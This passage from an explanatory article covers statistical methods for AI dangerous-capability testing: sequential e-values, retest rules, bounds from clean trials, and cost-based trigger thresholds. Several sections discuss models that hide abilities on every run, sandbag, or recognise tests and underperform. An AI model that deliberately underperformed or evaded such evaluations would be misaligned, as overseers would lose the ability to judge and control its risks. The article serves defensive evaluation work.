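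Farran's method keeps the 5% limit for an unlimited number of checkpoints. It spreads the initial stake over all possible starting dates, with half on the first checkpoint, a sixth on the second, a twelfth on the third and 1 / (t × (t + 1)) on checkpoint t. The early stakes shrink during a long safe period, but the later ones are still intact when the danger appears. In the series, this version raises the alarm at the seventh checkpoint. If the danger appeared after 50 safe checkpoints, the alarm would take about five more, because the stakes on late dates are small.

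Change detection also requires a definition of "before" and "after". In an example using the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, Shin and colleagues defined poor form as losing by at least one point per game on average and good form as winning by more than one. With an alarm level of 1,000, which corresponds to at least 1,000 games between false alarms, their method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The only assumption it needed about the distribution of scores was a maximum margin of 80 points. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), such methods were the first with a provable average run length for many problems of this kind.

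For dangerous capabilities, "before" should cover every level of ability below the danger line. Other methods, such as those in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), look for any change and don't need separate definitions of before and after. They are useful for checking that a finished model has stayed the same, but during training they would also flag harmless progress.

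### Why reused tasks can break the guarantee

Multiplying e-values across checkpoints is valid only if each new e-value averages at most 1 for a safe model, given all the earlier results. New tasks can meet this condition, but reused tasks often don't.

In the 50-task example, after a safe model crosses the threshold once, it has a 34% chance of crossing it again at the next checkpoint. The next e-value therefore averages 0.34 × 14 + 0.66 × 0.32, or about 5. Two crossings give a product of 14 × 14 = 196, far above the alarm level, although both may come from the same unlucky choice of tasks. A grader that wrongly accepts the same kind of answer at every checkpoint causes the same problem, even on new tasks.

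Averaging the e-values across checkpoints would still be valid, but the average can't exceed the largest e-value. With this bet, no e-value can exceed 14, so the alarm could never go off. An error budget is usually better for reused tasks because it remains valid under any correlation. Alternatively, the developer can reuse one set of tasks for routine comparison and multiply only the e-values from tasks that no earlier checkpoint has been tested on.

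### Retesting a crossing

Developers can also reduce false alarms by rerunning a test when a model crosses its threshold and counting the crossing only if it repeats. If the retest is independent, each test's false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Under an any-of rule with twenty tests, the chance of a false alarm falls from 64% to about 5%. But a dangerous model has to cross the threshold twice to be caught, so each test's miss rate rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%.

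That is still better than a Bonferroni correction, which holds each test to the same 0.25% false-alarm rate but misses 74% of dangerous models. The improvement comes from the extra data, which takes little work to collect while models are safe because a safe model needs only one retest on average. Running every test twice and averaging the two scores would lower the miss rate further, to about 40% at the same false-alarm rate, but would double the work.

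A retest on the same tasks helps much less. With the correlation of 0.64 from the earlier example, the any-of false-alarm rate falls only to 29%, and each test's miss rate still rises to 42%. A developer who plans to confirm crossings should therefore reserve tasks for the retest, and ideally a second grader.

The next checkpoint can also serve as the retest. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) counts an effect in online product experiments only if it is significant at several looks, which allows each look to be less strict. Over ten looks at level a, the average number of false crossings is 10 × a, so the chance of two or more is at most 10 × a / 2. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, each look can therefore use a level of 1%, instead of the 0.5% used when one crossing is enough, whatever the correlation between looks. However,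 the alarm must wait for a second crossing while training continues. Retesting the same checkpoint immediately avoids that wait.

### Retesting until the model clears

Retesting has the opposite effect if the developer repeats the whole procedure after each alarm and accepts the first clearance. If the procedure wrongly clears a dangerous model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one wrongful clearance in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. For the two-of-four rule, which misses 8.4% of dangerous models, the chance is 58%.

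Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, analyze the same problem in AI systems that write an answer, check it and revise it until the check passes. They prove that if a bad answer has at least a chance c of passing on every try, regardless of what happened on earlier tries, the chance that it passes within T tries is at least 1 − e^(−cT) (e ≈ 2.718). If c is 5%, the chance of passing within ten tries is at least 39%. The proof does not require the tries to be independent, so it also applies when a developer adjusts the model after each alarm without removing the dangerous capability.

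A developer may have a legitimate reason to retest, such as a grader that may have malfunctioned or new training that may have removed the capability. It should then set the number of retests in advance and base its decision on all valid runs, including those that set off the alarm.

A developer can also use e-values to decide when to clear a model, with no limit on retesting. The default assumption is now that the model is dangerous, and a high e-value is evidence that it is safe. A non-crossing has an e-value of 0.95 / 0.30 = 3.17, and a crossing has an e-value of 0.05 / 0.70 = 0.07. A run of twenty tests with one crossing averages 3.01. Three such runs multiply to 27, which exceeds the 20 needed for clearance. A dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of ever being cleared this way, however often the developer retests it.

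The guarantee fails if a dangerous model can hide its ability on every run, because the true miss rate is then far above the 30% used in the bet. Cho and Sun compare each score with a pool of known failures that had scored deceptively well, so they don't have to assume an error rate. In their experiment with a coding agent, this reduced premature releases of incorrect programs and still allowed many correct ones to be released. Doing the same for dangerous-capability tests would require a pool of dangerous models that had scored deceptively low, which few developers are likely to have.

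### How often to test

A model can become dangerous between two tests, so infrequent testing delays detection. However, frequent testing divides the error budget into smaller shares, which makes each test stricter. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly the capability grows and how large each test is.

Suppose a training run lasts 40 weeks, and the developer allows a 5% total chance of a false alarm for a model exactly at the danger line. At some point the model passes the line, and its average score then rises each week by half a standard deviation of the weekly test's noise. Each test has new errors, and the developer judges each result separately. The average delay between passing the line and the alarm is then:

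| Time between tests | Level per test | Delay, tests of equal size | Delay, equal number of tasks over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.125% | 5.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 0.5% | 7.1 weeks | 4.6 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 1.25% | 9.5 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

If the developer can add tests without making each one smaller, weekly testing is best despite its stricter significance level. But if the total number of tasks is fixed, testing every four weeks with four times as many tasks detects the danger about a week sooner than weekly testing, because larger tests are less noisy. Testing every ten weeks is too infrequent even with ten times as many tasks, because most of the delay is then spent waiting for the next test. Weekly testing would do better than the table suggests if the developer accumulated the results with a method such as CUSUM.

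The best interval between tests is shorter for a capability that grows faster. Calendar time may also be a poor way to set the interval, since a model can change more in one week of intensive training than in a month of minor adjustments. Spacing tests by the amount of training would make the expected growth between them more even.

A clearance also has to remain valid until the next test. If tests are four weeks apart, the average score in the example can rise between them by two standard deviations of the weekly test's noise. A developer who wants to stop the model before it passes the danger line must therefore set the threshold below the line by at least the growth expected between tests, which is smaller when tests are more frequent.

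The developer may also want to test sooner after a near miss. Under an error budget, this makes the timing depend on earlier results, which can raise the false-alarm rate. With e-values based on new tasks, the developer can run the next test at any time without weakening the guarantee.

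## What does a suite with no crossings prove?

If no test in a suite crosses its threshold, every rule described so far clears the model. The value of that result depends on how often a dangerous model would also produce it. The calculation is simplest when the model fails every attempt at a task, because it then depends only on the number of attempts.

### Counting failures

Call each attempt a trial, and suppose the model succeeds on each one independently with probability p. It then fails all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. If that probability is 5% or less, the developer can exclude a success rate of p at 95% confidence. The highest rate that n failures leave open is

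1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3 / n. This is the formula that limited a trigger rule's miss rate earlier, with trials of one model in place of labeled models.

| Failures without a success | Highest success rate left open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Excluding a 1% success rate therefore takes 299 trials. A 1% rate matters because an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

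*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same limit to software that detects AI-written text, on the conditions that the auditor fixes the number of trials in advance and does not count trials with a shared origin as independent. The second condition is hard to meet in dangerous-capability tests. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 trials, but if the model either always or never solves a given task, they count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

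For less extreme cases, Kaur makes a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of trials in each group of similar tasks and r is the correlation within a group. With 25 trials per group and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 299 trials count as about 88 independent trials.

Requiring zero successes also causes false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate to be excluded, gets through 299 trials without a success only 74% of the time. The developer can plan a larger test that tolerates a success or two:

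| Successes allowed | Trials needed to exclude a 1% rate | Chance of clearing a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing. A developer who starts with 299 trials, extends to 473 after one success and then to 628 after a second has three chances to clear the model. A model with a 1% success rate would then pass 9.3% of the time instead of 5%.

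### Stopping early

A developer who wants to decide after each trial whether to continue testing can use a *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The developer first chooses a dangerous success rate and an acceptable one. After each trial, the developer divides the probability of the results so far at the dangerous rate by their probability at the acceptable rate. Testing stops when this ratio is high enough to raise an alarm or low enough to clear the model.

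Suppose the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.1%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 10, and each failure multiplies it by 0.99 / 0.999, or about 0.991. If the developer raises the alarm when the ratio reaches 20 and clears the model when it falls to 1/20, the chance of each type of error is at most 5%, for the same reason that e-values limit false alarms.

A model that never succeeds is cleared after 332 trials. A single success delays clearance to trial 587, and two successes within the first 179 trials set off the alarm. A model with a 0.1% success rate needs about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the 628 in the fixed design that keeps both error rates within 5%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time sets off the alarm after about 20 trials.

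In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply this method to claims that a model lacks a capability. They report that when the capability really is absent, the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed test with the same guarantees. The saving comes from not having to plan for occasional successes that mostly don't happen. A perfect record takes more trials with this method, 332 in the example instead of 299.

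The choice of acceptable rate greatly affects how much testing is needed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of testing for assisted and automated driving, makes this point about a published method of choosing the second rate, which it calls arbitrary. In the example above, raising the acceptable rate from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the failures needed for clearance from 332 to 595. Lowering it to zero reduces them to 299, but then a single success sets off the alarm.

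Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive exact tests for a fixed number of trials and apply their methods to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the evaluators had run too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. This does not mean the models are dangerous, but an evaluator who cites ten failures in ten trials as evidence that a capability is absent has ruled out only success rates above 26%.

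### Ten capabilities and one release

Suppose a developer tests for ten capabilities and wants 95% confidence that all its claims of absence are correct. A Bonferroni correction allows each claim a tenth of the 5% chance of error, or 0.5%. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 528 straight failures per capability, or 5,280 in total, compared with 2,990 without the correction.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer this correction and another based on Simes's test, which uses the same rising limits as Benjamini-Hochberg. In its basic form, Simes's test can show only that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent, which isn't enough to justify releasing a model.

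A correction is necessary when the developer acts on the claims separately and wants to limit the chance of making even one mistake. For example, it might drop biological safeguards because of one result and cyber safeguards because of another. If the model has all ten capabilities at exactly the 1% level and the tests err independently, uncorrected tests wrongly declare at least one capability absent about 40% of the time.

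If a single release decision requires all ten tests to clear the model, it is an intersection-union test and therefore needs no correction. In that case, 299 trials per capability are enough, and using 528 would set a stricter standard than the developer asked for.

False alarms still accumulate, though. If the model has a 0.1% success rate in each of the ten fields, requiring no successes in 299 trials per field would stop it 95% of the time. Allowing up to two successes in 628 trials per field reduces that to 23%. The extra trials are therefore better used to tolerate rare successes than to make a correction that the decision doesn't require.

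Sharing trials between capabilities can save work only if the tests overlap. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study how many trials an evaluator needs to estimate a model's performance in several settings at once. In the worst case, where the settings have nothing in common, the trials needed grow at least in proportion to the number of settings. When the settings overlap enough, the evaluator can draw one set of tasks and reweight the results for each setting.

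### How much a clean result should change beliefs

A clean result can be statistically valid and still barely distinguish a dangerous model from an acceptable one. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful output in 0.1% of trials with one that does so in 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for n clean trials is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^n.

The ratio is 0.77 for 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%. The same 520 clean trials are much better evidence about common failures. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the trials cut the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one by a factor of about 14.

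If one possible rate is half the other, an evaluator needs 458 clean trials to shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate when the higher one is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. Kaur examined eight public test sets with 250 to 2,100 prompts and concluded that they suit common kinds of harm but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These figures compare rates that differ by only a factor of two, which are hard to tell apart. A developer who only needs to exclude a 1% rate can do so with 299 trials, even without knowing whether the true rate is closer to 0.1% or 0.05%.

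A more skilled search can achieve what extra prompts can't. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of nine, about the same shift as 4,400 clean prompts produce in the 0.1% example. If the campaign succeeded on 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns would shift the odds by a factor of about 7.6.

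The whole campaign counts as one trial, because an expert who adapts each prompt to the last reply is not making independent attempts. Estimating the 90% figure requires a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

### When an attacker can keep trying

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and the risk over a long attack depends on how much progress each failure erases. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes tasks with milestones that an AI agent must pass in order. The "checkpoints" in the title are save points within a task, not saved versions of a model.

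Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones. The evaluators prepared a starting state for each milestone and ran each model ten times from each state. Each model failed all 40 of its runs.

If all four milestones are equally hard, 40 failures leave open a success rate of up to 8.8% per milestone at 97.5% confidence. When every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of that from any given starting point is at most 0.088^4, or about 6 in 100,000. An agent with B attempts has B − 3 places to start such a streak, so its chance of finishing is at most

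(B − 3) × 0.0881^4.

This limit stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts, and the limit already exceeds 1% at 11 attempts. The paper's general formula also covers a task with one save point halfway through.

| What a failure destroys | Attempts for which the record supports a 1% risk limit |
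|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a halfway save point | 20 |
| Nothing but the attempt | 10 |

A computer-assisted proof extends the first figure to 185. If progress is kept, the record does not rule out a 99.9% chance that the agent finishes within 169 attempts. Keeping progress also increases the amount of testing a developer needs. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that limiting the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task takes about 1,200 failures if every failure resets the task and 16 million if progress is kept.

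Which case is realistic depends on the attack. An intruder who loses access to a network when discovered may have to start again, while someone debugging malicious code can save every working part. The lower figure is safer unless the developer has evidence that failures destroy progress.

Testing the milestones separately takes only 40 short runs, whereas showing directly that a complete run succeeds no more than 6 times in 100,000 would take about 61,000 failed runs of the whole task. But the shorter method gets this limit by multiplying the success rates of the four milestones. The limit holds only if the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attack, and the tests do not check this.

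That assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, finds a route around a milestone or reaches easier states than the evaluators prepared. It also fails if one hidden cause affects every step, such as a badly defended target that could make all four milestones easy. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates based on milestones can understate how often models complete the whole task.

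### Gaps between tests of different difficulty

A suite usually contains tests of different difficulty, and a model can pass the danger threshold without crossing any of them if few tests cover the range just above it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a simple model of this problem. It has four main assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and the tests can be put in order along it.
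- A test aimed above the model's true level never detects anything, so there are no false alarms.
- A *test-sensitivity function*, r(y), gives the rate at which tests around level y detect a model that has reached that level.
- Evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate of the danger.

If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance of missing the crossing is

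exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance of no detections for a model d units past the threshold is e^(−r × d). A suite with no detections therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model is up to about 3 / r units past the threshold, much as n failures in n attempts can't rule out a success rate of up to about 3 / n. More sensitive tests reduce that distance, but tests below the threshold do not affect it.

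In the main examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and danger rises by one unit per time step. The sensitivities in this table are the ones that reproduce the published results:

| Test sensitivity | Crossing still missed at level 10 | Average lag, if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.005% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
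| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The lag looks better in the last row than in the second only because it excludes the 41% of cases in which the suite never detects the crossing. If the threshold lies above level 6, where the weak tests begin, the suite misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The estimate of danger is also biased downward. If the sensitivity r is constant, the estimate settles at about 1 / r below the true level, which is half a unit when r is 2 and two units when r is 0.5. The gap widens quickly once the model becomes too capable for the good tests to measure. A developer could then see nearly flat results and conclude that progress had slowed.

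Putting all the effort into tests above the threshold would catch more crossings but give little advance warning. Bova and colleagues therefore advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers. They also warn that competition between developers may cut spending on new tests just as models reach the levels those tests would cover.

The model is more useful for planning a suite than for calculating its actual miss rate. Bova and colleagues examined evaluations by two testing organizations, METR and Apollo Research, and found it hard to infer sensitivities from them. A single scale is also a poor fit for a suite that covers both biology and hacking. Bova and colleagues left false alarms and upper limits on danger to later work. The 2026 papers on clean results derive upper limits on success rates for particular tasks, but not on a general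 scale of danger.

### What more trials cannot fix

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct flaws in the test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in real use. The developer picks the measure, builds a substitute task, draws out the model's best performance on it and extrapolates to real use. Extra trials improve only the measurement of performance on the substitute task.

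Barnett and Thiergart doubt that observed behavior can establish such an upper limit, because no principled method shows whether elicitation was good enough. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, where evaluators only need to find more of the model's capabilities than an attacker could. Evaluators may have an advantage if they can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training.

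That advantage is more plausible against amateurs than against a government, and it largely disappears if the model's weights leak. It doesn't help against a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to draw out.

Weak elicitation limits what repeated trials can show. Suppose safe and dangerous models are equally common, and safe ones never succeed at the task. For 10% of dangerous models, elicitation fails so badly that they never succeed either, and the rest succeed in 1% of trials. After 299 failures, the chance that a model is dangerous is still about 13%, and no number of further failures can bring it below 9.1%. Halving the rate of failed elicitation to 5% would lower the chance to 8.8% after the same 299 failures.

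Deliberate underperformance is harder to measure because the positive control may not reveal it. Kaur points out that a procedure that works on a cooperative reference model may be much less effective on one that recognizes the test. Fine-tuning can help when evaluators have examples of the task done well. According to Barnett and Thiergart, it fails for abilities beyond human skill and for new kinds of attack, because nobody can supply such examples.

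UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says a developer who argues that a model is incapable of serious harm should show low scores and also explain why the evaluation was sufficient, for example with evidence that it followed best practices against sandbagging and weak elicitation. The institute considers such an argument good evidence for models with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach the danger threshold.

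Some dangers have no direct test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot directly find out whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help. They have to rely on substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen, and choosing good ones takes an enormous amount of work on possible threats. Barnett and Thiergart write that a model trained on genomic data as well as text might identify biological threats that its evaluators had never considered.

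Even in a well-tested field, a low average success rate can hide a few tasks on which the model always succeeds. Suppose the model always breaks into 10 of 10,000 kinds of server and never into the others. A random sample of 299 kinds would miss all ten about 74% of the time, yet an attacker who knew which ten to target would succeed with the model on the first try.

Wu and colleagues prove that if a model appears perfect but makes a few hidden errors, which can be anywhere, an evaluator who sees only its answers may need a number of queries comparable to the number of possible tasks divided by the number of errors. The same reasoning applies to hidden successes, and in the server example that ratio is 1,000. To use fewer queries, the evaluator needs to know something about how the tasks are related, such as which kinds of server share the same weaknesses.

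## How should the costs of the two errors set the rule?

Requiring fewer crossings makes missed triggers rarer but false alarms more common, so a developer can't use error rates alone to decide how many crossings to require. That decision also depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse a missed trigger is than a false alarm.

### Expected loss

For each model tested, the average cost of errors is

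base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm.

The *base rate* is the share of tested models that have the dangerous capability. The two costs affect the choice of rule only through their ratio, so a false alarm can count as 1 and a missed trigger as R, the *cost ratio*.

The same costs determine whether to fire the trigger for a particular model. Suppose that, given its test results, the model is dangerous with probability p. Clearing it then costs p × R on average, and firing the trigger costs 1 − p. Firing is cheaper if

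p > 1 / (1 + R).

If a missed trigger is as bad as 999 false alarms, the developer should act on anything above a 0.1% chance of danger.

Weather forecasters have a similar rule, which *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies to Aesop's fable. Six villagers lose $60 of work if they run to help for an hour, and $600 if a wolf takes three sheep. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 60 / 600, or 10%, and as many as 90% of his cries could be false alarms. The villagers lose the $60 even when the wolf is real, so a miss costs them $540 more than responding would. That is nine times the cost of a false alarm, and 1 / (1 + 9) gives the same 10%.

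Before any testing, p is the base rate. If the base rate is 2% and R is above 49, firing is the better choice without any test results. Clearance is then justified only if the suite's results lower p far enough, so "dangerous until shown safe" follows from the costs without a separate argument.

Kaur uses this reasoning to decide how many clean trials are enough. In the earlier comparison of 1% and 0.5% rates of harmful output, clearance takes 915 clean trials if the two rates are equally likely and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the chance of the higher rate is 2% instead, 142 are enough.

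### Twenty tests and a 2% base rate

The next table applies the formula to the twenty example tests, using Pollanen's error rates for a latent correlation of 0.3. Of every 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe.

| Crossings required | False alarms per 1,000 models | Missed triggers per 1,000 models | Share of alarms that are true | Cost ratios for which the rule is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
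| 1 (any-of) | 436 | 0.02 | 4% | 3,900 to 29,000 |
| 2 | 227 | 0.07 | 8% | 1,000 to 3,900 |
| 3 | 127 | 0.17 | 13% | 310 to 1,000 |
| 4 | 75 | 0.34 | 21% | 130 to 310 |
| 5 | 45 | 0.58 | 30% | 55 to 130 |

The limits in the last column come from comparing neighboring rules. Moving from two required crossings to one lowers the miss rate from 0.36% to 0.094% and raises the false-alarm rate from 23.2% to 44.5%. The move pays off if

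0.02 × (0.0036 − 0.00094) × R > 0.98 × (0.445 − 0.232),

which means R must be above about 3,900. The same calculation gives about 1,000 for two crossings against three, and 310 for three against four. Above 29,000, even a suite with no crossings leaves too high a chance of danger to justify clearance.

Only 20 of the 456 any-of alarms (4%) come from dangerous models, but ignoring them all could still be a serious mistake. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, clearing all 456 models would be as bad as 20,000 false alarms, while stopping them all would cause only 436. With a three-of-twenty rule, about 13% of alarms come from dangerous models, and the same argument applies.

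That argument justifies acting on the alarms as a group, but not choosing any-of over a rule that requires more crossings. Nearly all of the 20 dangerous models cross several thresholds, so the other rules catch them too. Among models with exactly one crossing, only about 1 in 3,900 is dangerous. These are the only models that any-of flags and a two-of-twenty rule doesn't, so the choice between those two rules should depend on the 1-in-3,900 figure rather than the 4% average.

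The limits also depend on the base rate, which people usually have to guess for a new capability. At a base rate of 0.2%, requiring three crossings is better than requiring four only if a miss is more than about 3,100 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, that ratio falls to 57. A rule that suits today's models may therefore become too lenient as dangerous capabilities become more common, even if its error rates stay the same.

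The table changes if 1% of dangerous models hide on every test and so never cross any threshold. The any-of rule is then never the best choice. The two-of-twenty rule is best for cost ratios from about 1,000 to 2,800, and above that the developer should withhold clearance regardless of the test results. At high cost ratios, the developer therefore needs better elicitation or safeguards that don't depend on the tests.

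### What each error costs

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response it triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that stop and reset a robot when they predict that it will fail. One monitor had a target false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 7.25%. It caught 88% of failures, but needless resets wasted so much time that the monitor was worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below about 1%. A conventional 5% level can therefore be far too high when responding to a false alarm wastes a lot of time.

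For an AI developer, a false alarm can mean weeks of delay, lost revenue and staff time spent on safeguards that the model doesn't need. Users lose whatever the model would have done for them in the meantime. Bostrom (2026) considers an extreme case of this loss in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing AI far beyond human ability to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since people alive today will die without major medical advances. If only the interests of existing people count, developing such AI is often worthwhile in his models even when the probability of catastrophe is high.

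*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out the view that humanity's long-term survival should take priority. On that view, a miss would be far worse. Expected-value calculations like these also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten, which many people would reject. The argument is also about when to develop superintelligence, while most false alarms would delay a single model, and for much less time.

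A developer that pauses can also lose its lead over rivals. If the rivals are less careful, a false alarm might increase overall danger. But developers can abuse this argument, because each can make it about the others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a related problem with measuring only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. If the baseline includes models already on the market, each release may seem to add little while the total risk keeps rising.

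A missed trigger matters mainly because it can lead to irreversible harm, such as an epidemic or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms. Some regulators go further and give large accidents extra weight. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with 10 deaths, but only a 1 in 10 million chance of one with 100 deaths. An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be a hundred times less likely, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times less likely.

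The developer bears much of the cost of a false alarm, while the public bears most of the harm from a missed trigger. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore give missed triggers too little weight. Koessler and colleagues argue that, for this reason, regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly says that, when rules decide which companies need an audit, stakeholders may differ in how many needless audits they would tolerate to avoid overlooking a dangerous company.

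### When false alarms weaken the trigger

Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore alarms or loosen the rule that triggers them. A sensitive rule may then catch less than a more lenient one.

Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that people comply less often when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In one case, acting costs 1% of the loss it prevents, so the simple rule is to warn at a 1% chance. With moderately impatient users, the best threshold rises to about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half. When confident forecasts are rare and users are very impatient, raising the threshold cuts the expected cost by less than 5%. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) models flood warnings and finds that forecasters should avoid false alarms even when false alarms have no direct cost, because people stop responding. Both results depend on assumptions about how quickly trust falls.

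The evidence on how people respond to false alarms is mixed. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a cockpit alert as it became more prone to false alarms. Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf* cautions that people often take warning fatigue for granted. Mackie (2023) writes in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that repeated false alarms can weaken the response, but people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was false.

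*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) analyzed nine years of changes to Sigma, a public collection of computer security rules that flag suspicious activity. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers often loosen it by adding an exclusion, such as "ignore this if the backup program did it". They added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years.

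False alarms were probably a major reason for adding exclusions. Terms such as "false positive" and "noisy" appeared in the descriptions of 31% of the changes that added exclusions, compared with 3% of changes that left a rule's exclusions alone or only rewrote them. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that alone covered an attack technique as on rules with backups, although the first group had only 71 exclusions. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that an exclusion removes the alerts that would have prompted someone to reconsider it.

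The ratio of 5.4 to 1 does not apply to AI trigger rules. A security team can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, while an AI developer makes a few major decisions a year and can review each one. Many exclusions were also sensible, and the study did not measure whether they caused anyone to miss an attack. But AI developers seem likely to face the same basic pressure to loosen their rules. A false alarm is obvious and disruptive, while a missed trigger may go unnoticed for months, so experience mostly gives a developer reasons to loosen the rule. The pressure may even be stronger for AI developers, because each false alarm can delay a product.

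In the example with twenty tests, this could backfire. If a developer tests ten safe models and their results are independent, an any-of rule has an 89% chance of raising at least three false alarms, compared with 13% for a three-of-twenty rule. If the developer reacts to the false alarms by requiring seven crossings, the miss rate rises to 6.6%, more than seven times the rate under a three-of-twenty rule that stayed in place.

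Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest giving exclusions an expiry or review date. Similarly, any loosening of a trigger rule would lapse unless someone renewed it with evidence. A developer should also announce in advance how many false alarms it expects, so nobody mistakes them for proof the rule is broken.

### Cost-based rules in committees of AI models

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested whether accounting for costs and correlated errors improves a voting rule. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as checking whether a program was correct. They used half the items to estimate how often the models erred and how strongly their errors were correlated. They then chose how many approvals each committee should require and measured the resulting losses on the other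 half.

Li and Hai's loss formula is equivalent to the one above. It counts each wrongly rejected item as 1 and each wrongly accepted item as R, after weighting by how common bad items are. The average scaled loss was 60.25 with majority voting, 52.50 when they set the threshold by cost but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 when they also modeled the correlation between errors. Accounting for costs therefore produced 82% of the improvement, although modeling the correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

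Correlation may matter more for dangerous-capability tests because a miss is worse relative to a false alarm. At a 2% base rate, the weights that Li and Hai tried treat a miss as only 12 to 196 times as bad as a false alarm. Suppose instead that a miss is 500 times as bad. A developer who assumes that the twenty tests err independently would require six crossings, but at a latent correlation of 0.3 the best rule requires three. At that correlation, the six-crossing rule's errors are as bad as 477 false alarms per 1,000 models, compared with 213 for the three-crossing rule.

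The measured correlations were also higher than the 0.3 used here. Li and Hai found an average latent correlation of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families, counting only the pairs for which they could estimate it. They compared the errors of different models judging the same items, so the correlation between tests of one model could be quite different.

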